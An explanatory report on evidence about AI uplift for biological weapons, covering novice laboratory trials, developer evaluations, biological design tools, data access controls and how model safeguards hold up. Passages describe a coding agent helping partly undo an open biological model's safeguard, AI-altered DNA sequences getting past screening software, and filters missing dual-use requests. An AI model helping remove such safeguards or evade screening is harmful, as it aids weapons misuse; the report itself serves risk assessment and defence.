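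Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons is about which of these results is the better guide. Tacit knowledge is central to that argument. For example, a beginner can read that cells should look healthy and still not recognise a healthy dish of them.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Active Site, a US non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

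The five tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. Three of them made up the core series of steps. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

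People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so refusals did not hide what the models could contribute. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but could not ask anyone a question. A real attacker could ask people, and might get from a helpful stranger some of the help attributed to AI in the trial.

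Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter, left it unchanged or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish, but it can't rule out a large increase in their chances.

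The range is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more AI users had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

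### Signs of a smaller benefit

Most participants never finished the sequence, but their results on individual tasks are more informative. AI users had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), where 69 per cent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80 per cent and 63 per cent, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, though, because it excludes everyone who dropped out, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between the two groups.

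Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The lower limit is higher than in the first analysis because the model uses many more successes and failures. The upper limits match only by coincidence, since the first range concerns finishing the whole core sequence and this one concerns a single task. They turned to this analysis only after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance. It suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely.

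Amodei estimated a doubling or tripling by mid-2025. Both ranges include a doubling but not a tripling. The trial tests only part of his claim, because he was writing about more than laboratory technique.

AI users also got further before they got stuck. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Getting further matters for someone who has more than eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the overall result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect, with signs of a modest one.

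Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. The result therefore doesn't show that the nine who finished could have made a dangerous virus. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies and has an interest in reassuring results. Hong and colleagues write that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered the main test before the work began, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

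### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish the core sequence. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

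| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from both actual rates, and superforecasters' were the closest. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do with or without AI, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the improvement they expected from AI was the smallest in the table and close to the later pooled estimate of 1.4. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists.

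The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to raise the risk less than fivefold, presumably because an attacker must also complete many other steps and because some outbreaks would be accidents that involve no novices.

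The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had just overestimated the 2025 result by a factor of five, but Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have tended to exceed forecasts.

Repeating the trial would resolve more than another survey would. One of its authors, writing for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the work takes a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The author proposes running a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule would work for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model would learn the result too late to act on it.

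### Questions on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported the opposite result. The researchers worked at or with Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

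Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, and when AI helps, the ratio of the odds is always larger than the ratio of the accuracies. The effect is still large, and the whole interval lies above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

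Experts working without AI also took four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. In a test on solving practical problems in virology, novices scored 5 per cent alone and 28 per cent with AI, while experts scored 22 per cent. Experts did better on the fourth, a test on molecular biology, scoring 33 per cent against 25 per cent for novices with AI. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had ample time.

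The study has a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and written questions. They switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next in a fixed order, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants found the questions from two of the tests online. These flaws could change the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since AI users did better on seven of the eight sets.

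On the eighth set, the AI group scored 53 per cent and the internet group 58, which is no real difference. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which this task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the benefit of AI, because nobody needed help finding the key source. Their explanation is uncertain, because refusals by some models and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected this set. If it is right, part of the measured uplift comes from help with searching the literature, and it would be smaller for anyone who already knew what to read.

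### Why the two results differ

Participants in both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference.

One reason is that the studies measured success differently. On a multiple-choice question, if a model can produce the right answer, the participant needs nothing else. In the laboratory, someone has to carry out the model's advice, notice when the work goes wrong and start again, for weeks. A model could improve many of the decisions in such a project without changing how many people finish it. Hong and colleagues saw something close to this, as AI users got further but did not finish more often.

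Tacit knowledge probably accounts for another part. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone handle cells seems to convey things that a written answer leaves out. But the trial also suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge can be overcome. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI.

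The novices also made poor use of the models. On most of the on-screen tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had several models to choose from. In molecular biology, the model scored 49 per cent and the novices 25 per cent. Models can comment on a picture of a dish or a machine, but 40 per cent of AI users in the laboratory never uploaded a photograph, even though all the AI users had received four hours of training in how to use AI.

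It is less clear what better use would look like. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense when the model is more accurate than the user and a wrong answer loses only one mark. In the laboratory, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Heavier use of AI did not predict success in cell culture either. A beginner who trusts every answer will also act on the wrong ones, and may lose days before discovering the mistake.

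How long the gap lasts depends on which explanation matters most. If beginners mainly fail to get good answers out of the models, better products, more practice or an agent that asks for a photograph at the right moment could close much of it within a few years. If they mainly lack manual skill, progress in language models will narrow the gap more slowly, unless automated laboratory robots take over the work.

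### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial's result was in the same direction as the laboratory result, but even less certain. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

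On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed all the stages, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. One person in each group then failed the final chemical check for the protein, leaving three successes with AI and two without. A difference of one person between groups of five is very weak evidence of the size of an effect, and the researchers had not designed the pilot to measure one. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so some of the successes in both groups were partly due to that help.

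The staff's observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of the AI that could see and speak distracted the volunteers and kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version that replaced it was more reliable, but its wordy answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and suggest that developers could limit misuse by restricting a model's explanations of how to operate particular equipment. That would also hinder students, who need the same explanations.

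### Plans on paper

Until 2025, published trials, including the inconclusive RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024, mostly tested whether AI helped people write a plan. RAND's study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, so it has little bearing on what models can do now. Such trials were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who got up to two days to draft a plan.

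A much larger trial followed in July 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon and a contractor had 527 non-experts write plans for invented attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and one group wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to revise it. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each was written, and nobody carried out any part of them.

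Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Only the radiological plans met the criterion for "material" uplift, and Amazon changed the model and retested it before release. To meet the criterion, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. The model could therefore have helped with biology to a smaller degree without meeting it. The trial also covered only one company's model, and other companies' models may be better at biology.

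Experts judged that 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biology work contained instruction as good as an expert teacher's, yet the plans did not materially improve. This fits the pattern in the other studies, in which a good answer from a model does not by itself make the user capable.

### Developers' trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has also tested people with more training than beginners. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus by a published method. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail.

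The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. No one produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as its sign of a notable ability. Because a single critical failure makes a protocol fail, the drop from 6.6 to 4.3 would not help someone who followed the protocol blindly, but someone able to find and correct the errors would have fewer to fix.

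The trend from model to model is less steady than it looks from those two numbers. People using Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, and they could spread their hours over four days instead of three. With groups this small, luck and conditions can affect the results as much as the model does. Mythos Preview, working as an agent without a biologist, averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the people who used it. Trained biologists, like the novices in the screen study, seem to have added little to what the model could do alone on a written task.

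In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model elaborated on unworkable ideas without questioning them. The card reports no comparison group, so the trial shows how good the plans were but can't measure uplift.

By June 2026 the evidence looked stronger. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic set a beneficial task instead: protecting a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a person skilled at using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

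Everyone in that exercise had the model, so the time saving is the graders' estimate. The exercise does suggest that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge when the user has a doctorate in a neighbouring field. In the attack scenarios, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

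Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better because they noticed technical problems the model had missed, although graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In attack exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

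Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to create new kinds of weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree that this is probably right but object that it depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also object that Anthropic did not ask any outside organisation to check the assessment, as it did for some other risks. For known weapons, Anthropic already acts as if its models could significantly help people with a basic technical education. No trial has shown that such people can complete the laboratory work, but this precaution is reasonable because the existing trials can rule out so little.

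### Are novices the wrong people to study?

A sceptic could say that all the novice trials test the wrong people. A trained biologist who lacks one technique needs far less help from a model than a beginner who lacks all of them, and could tell good advice from bad. The people behind the worst past cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, had training. If models help skilled people first, a trial that finds no benefit for novices could reassure governments after the danger has already grown.

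Untrained attackers could matter as much as trained ones because there are far more untrained people. Suppose that a country has 100 million adults without training in biology and 100,000 with it, and that one in a million in either group wants to cause an epidemic. There would then be 100 untrained would-be attackers and 0.1 trained ones. If an untrained attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a trained one has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 for each group. These figures are invented, but they show that neither group can be ignored on principle. If AI then multiplied the untrained attackers' chances by 1.4 and the trained attackers' by 3, the trained group would account for about two-thirds of expected successful attacks.

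It is unclear whether AI helps skilled people more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial was unlikely to detect such an effect.

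Several experts who tested Mythos Preview said, by contrast, that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression could be misleading, since people are also worst at noticing errors in fields they don't know.

None of these studies compared experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. The METR author considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are expensive and difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could avoid that last problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without, in random order. The tasks would have to be hard enough that experts sometimes fail, but harmless if they succeed.

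## AI tools that design biological molecules

Biological design tools predict or propose proteins, genes and genomes. Skilled users matter even more for these tools than for language models, because few unskilled people have been able to operate them. Universities build most of them, many cost little to train, and developers often put them online for anyone to use. Rules meant for a few large chatbot companies therefore suit them poorly, and heavy restrictions could delay medical research.

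### Medical uses

The benefits of AI in biology include faster drug discovery, better design of the mRNA used in some vaccines, and improved cell therapies for individual patients, according to the Belfer Center. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a biological AI model that in 2025 generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed researchers towards a possible treatment.

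Many AI-designed proteins don't work as intended, so laboratories still have to test them. Bengio and colleagues think the tools speed up research anyway, because testing a computer's designs takes much less time than producing designs by hand.

The same result can be both useful and dangerous. If a tool correctly predicts how a virus might change, vaccine makers can prepare for the change, but someone else could try to make the same change deliberately.

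### Many small developers

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Universities built the vast majority. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable, so rules for companies would still apply to some influential tools. The database can't show what drug companies build for their own use.

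These tools can be fairly cheap to build. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. Three graduate students at MIT built an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 2's successor in four months. A law that covers only models above a set amount of training computation would miss many such tools, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computation is a good indicator of their danger.

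Refusals are also harder to build into design tools than into chatbots. A chatbot user has to describe the task in words, which a filter can check, but a design tool user may enter only a sequence and get back a score or another sequence, with no stated purpose for a filter to judge. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that developers work in 76 countries under different laws.

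The share of these tools that counts as open depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe most of them as open-weight, but Epoch AI found that about 23 per cent of the models in its database came with their weights. It also found that 58 per cent came with the code needed to run them and 46 per cent with their training data, while 3.8 per cent were available solely through an interface that the developer could monitor. Withholding the weights of a small model also gives less protection than withholding those of a frontier language model, because a skilled group may be able to afford to train its own version.

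### The RAND index

RAND Europe, where Zakaria works, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated the tools together. The researchers found 1,131 tools, 890 of them by searching the scientific literature. They shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced and chose 57 of those to assess, aiming for a variety of tasks and designs. They gave each of the 57 a combined rating based on how much its abilities could help with misuse and how mature and available it was.

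| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. That share is partly a result of the rating method, which took availability into account, so an open tool was more likely to be rated red than an equally capable one with restricted access.

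The 23 per cent doesn't apply to biological tools in general either, because the researchers deliberately picked advanced ones. If none of the tools they left out deserved a red rating, about 1 per cent of all 1,131 tools would be red. The ratings also identify which tools deserve a closer look, but don't measure how much any of them would help an attacker. Zakaria recommends urgent further testing of the priority tools.

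Such an index becomes outdated quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that would track new tools continuously and give developers a calculator for assessing their own tools. It would publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments.

Few developers of biological models build in safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that fewer than 3 per cent of the more than 360 models in an earlier survey had any. In Epoch AI's newer and larger database the figure is 3.2 per cent, but frontier language models account for over half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models it is 1.4 per cent.

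These figures make the gap look somewhat worse than it is. A tool that improves an industrial enzyme may need no safeguard, and half of the advanced tools RAND assessed needed no immediate action. A count of the red tools with working safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI did not test the safeguards it counted.

### An AI-designed virus

Researchers have used generative AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked when the researchers made them in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues call this the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. It is an advance on designing single proteins, because all the parts of a virus have to work together. Such viruses might be useful in medicine, where doctors are studying them as a treatment for antibiotic-resistant infections.

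The result is much weaker evidence about human disease. A virus that infects bacteria doesn't have to overcome a human immune system or spread from person to person. Specialists with a laboratory made these viruses, so the experiment can't show what a novice could do with the same software.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) propose that governments and developers agree on which abilities are dangerous enough to test for before a model's release. They base these "capabilities of concern" on decades of debate about risky laboratory research. They would give priority to abilities that could help start a pandemic.

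Pannu and colleagues prefer to test AI tools for abilities rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. A list of pathogens makes a rule easy to follow, but like the lists of chemicals, it can miss new threats and give a false sense of security.

Under the proposal, experts would turn each ability into a standard test suited to the type of model. They would decide in advance what result was unacceptable and how to respond, such as by removing data, restricting access or starting a government review. Panjabi's triggers work similarly. A model that passed could go to researchers without further delay, so good tests would protect harmless tools from blanket restrictions.

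Much of the danger still lay in the future when Pannu and colleagues wrote their paper. They judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the paper's example abilities.

The proposal has practical difficulties, several of which Pannu and colleagues acknowledge. The only sure way to learn whether a new biological design works is to make it, and making a dangerous one could cause the accident that the test is meant to prevent. Testing with harmless stand-ins avoids this risk, but a model may do better or worse on them than on the real task. Some companies also keep their tests secret to avoid giving attackers ideas, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

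Academic researchers may object to the consequences of a failed test, because universities reward them for publishing their code and weights, which lets others check and build on the work. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* warns that academics may resist closed models more than companies do, but suggests that they may also be more willing to adopt a culture of responsibility.

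Voluntary testing has not become common. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, signed a commitment to evaluate their systems before release. Epoch AI found such evaluations for only 2.3 per cent of the models in its database. About two-thirds of the evaluated models were frontier language models, and only roughly nine were specialised. The signatories didn't build most of the other models, so the figure doesn't prove that they broke their commitment, but it shows that a promise by some developers has little effect on practice across a large field.

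A developer whose tool fails a test can offer restricted access instead of publishing the tool openly or withholding it entirely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access according to risk, with checks on who the users are and whether their work is legitimate. Managed access would also let the developer see how people use the tool. A university group would have to find staff to run those checks, probably for years after the grant that paid for the tool ended.

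### Limits on data

Controls could also start earlier, with the data that developers need for training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of protection. Most data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover data that link a pathogen's genes to its behaviour. To use these data, researchers would have to prove their identity and get their project approved. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the restrictions would affect an estimated 1 per cent of biological data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach.

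Restricting access to data may control these tools better than restricting computing power, because good data are scarce and expensive. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the public collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion to assemble, about 12,000 times as much as training the model.

There is also some evidence that withholding data works. The developers of two families of biological models left out certain sensitive data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. In chemistry, by contrast, Campbell and colleagues found that leaving out the sensitive compounds achieved little. But anyone with an open-weight model can try to add missing public data back, so here too limits would help most with new datasets.

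The most serious objection is that access controls could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia by an admirer of the proposal, examines how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Data on a dangerous new virus are among the most likely to need protection, but vaccine makers also need them immediately. If infections doubled every five days, they would quadruple during a ten-day wait for approval.

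Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Advance approval for established laboratories and an emergency exemption could shorten the wait. These measures would do less to help outsiders make unexpected contributions, since outsiders can use an open database without anyone having to predict that they will be useful.

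The case for limits also depends on how much a dangerous model needs restricted data. Righetti and colleagues consider data a strong bottleneck but say they are quite uncertain. Some narrow abilities may require little data, and AI agents might help people compile new datasets from public information.

### Coding agents as operators

Until recently, biological design tools were hard to use. A user had to pick a suitable tool, prepare the input, often type commands instead of clicking buttons, and interpret a technical result. Analysts therefore tended to associate language models with novices and design tools with experts.

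Righetti and colleagues, writing for GovAI in April 2026, argue that coding agents weaken this division. An agent can run a design tool for someone who couldn't run it themselves, and can let an expert try far more designs. Agents may also help people remove a tool's safeguards or build new tools. In a small demonstration, one of the three writers, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to partly undo the safeguard of an open biological model in a weekend.

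The demonstration is more a warning about future models than a present danger. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk because better ones were already public. The demonstration also lacked a comparison with someone doing the same work without an agent, and an AI engineer is a novice in only one of the two fields involved. Chance could also explain part of the measured effect.

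RAND tested seven AI agents in a larger study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Many scored around 80 per cent on questions about which tool suits which job, but all of them did worse when the question came as part of a realistic project. The agents could operate the tools in some trials, but most did so inconsistently, and giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. A user who couldn't recognise a bad result might not notice these failures.

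If agents become reliable, controls that rely on programming being difficult will become much less effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards inside individual design tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. Righetti and colleagues want developers to verify the users of powerful tools, and governments to protect new sensitive data and require DNA screening. Screening will also need regular updates. Microsoft researchers found that AI-altered sequences could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers were using, and upgraded versions now catch some of them.

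Developers could also make their coding agents refuse to help. In RAND's test, the leading closed models often declined tasks that involved viruses or other obvious risks, but the agent in GovAI's demonstration never refused. One possible reason is that filters are designed to catch dangerous questions about biology, while altering a biological model looks like ordinary programming. Righetti and colleagues want companies to test whether their agents will help with such alterations and to extend their filters to cover them. That will be difficult, because a scientist who adapts a model for vaccine research may ask an agent for almost the same programming work.

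## How well safeguards on AI models hold

Developers of hosted models combine several safeguards because each one misses some kinds of misuse. Published evidence suggests these safeguards stop many openly dangerous requests but are much less effective against trained people whose work could also have a peaceful purpose. Users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models entirely, and by recent measures the best of those models are three to seven months behind the best hosted ones.

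### What each measure can catch

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model can't reproduce a document it was not trained on, however the user phrases the request. But it may still work out the content from related material, and the user may find the document elsewhere. Removing material does little to prevent hacking, which depends on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

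Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusing takes almost no resources and deters people who ask openly for something harmful. But the model has access only to the conversation, so it usually can't determine who the user is or what they will do with the answer.

Filters, or classifiers, check both requests and answers. They can block an answer that the model would have given, and a developer can update them without retraining the model. Filters can also redirect a request instead of ending the conversation. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable passes the security questions it flags to a less capable model. This still gives honest users some help while denying attackers the more capable model's answers.

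Account monitoring means checking a user's requests for patterns over days or weeks. One question about steering a drone could come from a hobbyist, but several hundred about guidance, targets and explosives probably didn't come from one. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has helped, and staff can then ban the account but can't take back what the user has learned or built. It also requires records. Anthropic keeps requests to Fable for 30 days for this purpose, which customers with confidential data may dislike.

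With checked access, a company offers its models' strongest abilities only to people whose identity, employer and purpose it has verified. This helps when a request alone doesn't reveal its purpose. But it shuts out capable people who have no well-known employer, and it may let in a state weapons laboratory with excellent credentials.

Imperfect safeguards can work well together if they fail on different requests. Suppose that refusal, filters and monitoring each catch 80 per cent of harmful requests, and that their failures are independent. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get past all three. But a request that gets past a filter because it looks harmless will often get past the model and the monitoring staff for the same reason. If one harmful request in ten looks so ordinary that no safeguard catches it, and the safeguards catch the rest at the same rates as before, almost 11 per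 cent get through, about 13 times as many.

### Risk levels in company policies

Several companies decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. They test each new model, assign it a risk level and apply the measures for that level. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and first used ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule that out. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in the decision was Anthropic's own trials with novices, which showed that AI help made them notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

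A risk report from Anthropic lists the ASL-3 measures for chemical and biological weapons: filters that work during the conversation, monitoring afterward, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, investigations of misuse, rapid repairs, and protection of the model's weights against theft. These measures were meant mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it was confident in 2025 that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It is no longer sure, so newer models such as Claude Fable 5 also block a wide range of dual-use research questions.

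The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has two levels. "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and "Critical" means it could open new ones. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute considers that rating consistent with the models' success on its hardest practice network. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out in November, so the highest rating doesn't keep a model off the market, and the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards work.

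One weakness of these levels is that the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has crossed a threshold. Some laws now require companies to publish such policies, so outsiders can at least notice when one changes.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, withholding it from general release and giving it only to selected defenders of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The figure comes from Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, and does not show how many of the flaws were repaired. Even so, owners of that software had a chance to act before attackers could use a similar model. By Anthropic's account, this advantage lasted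 about five months, until the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities.

### What Anthropic blocked and missed

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes how its safeguards performed against real users. The biology filter did well on the subjects it was built for. In May, it blocked every exchange in which a user wanted help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on the stronger models restricted that work to two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks those two models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

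Bans were less effective. The grant application had come through a service that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days and used another company's model for requests that Claude would have refused. The filter that kept Claude from helping with the application couldn't stop other models from helping. A common legal minimum for safeguards would help only if it covered the other company too.

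In three more cases the safeguards let most of the work through. Because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about pox viruses in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, work they described as largely for medical purposes. The filter allowed this by design, since it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that no filter can allow the good uses of such research and block the bad ones when the requests look the same. It now thinks limiting access to vetted users is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities.

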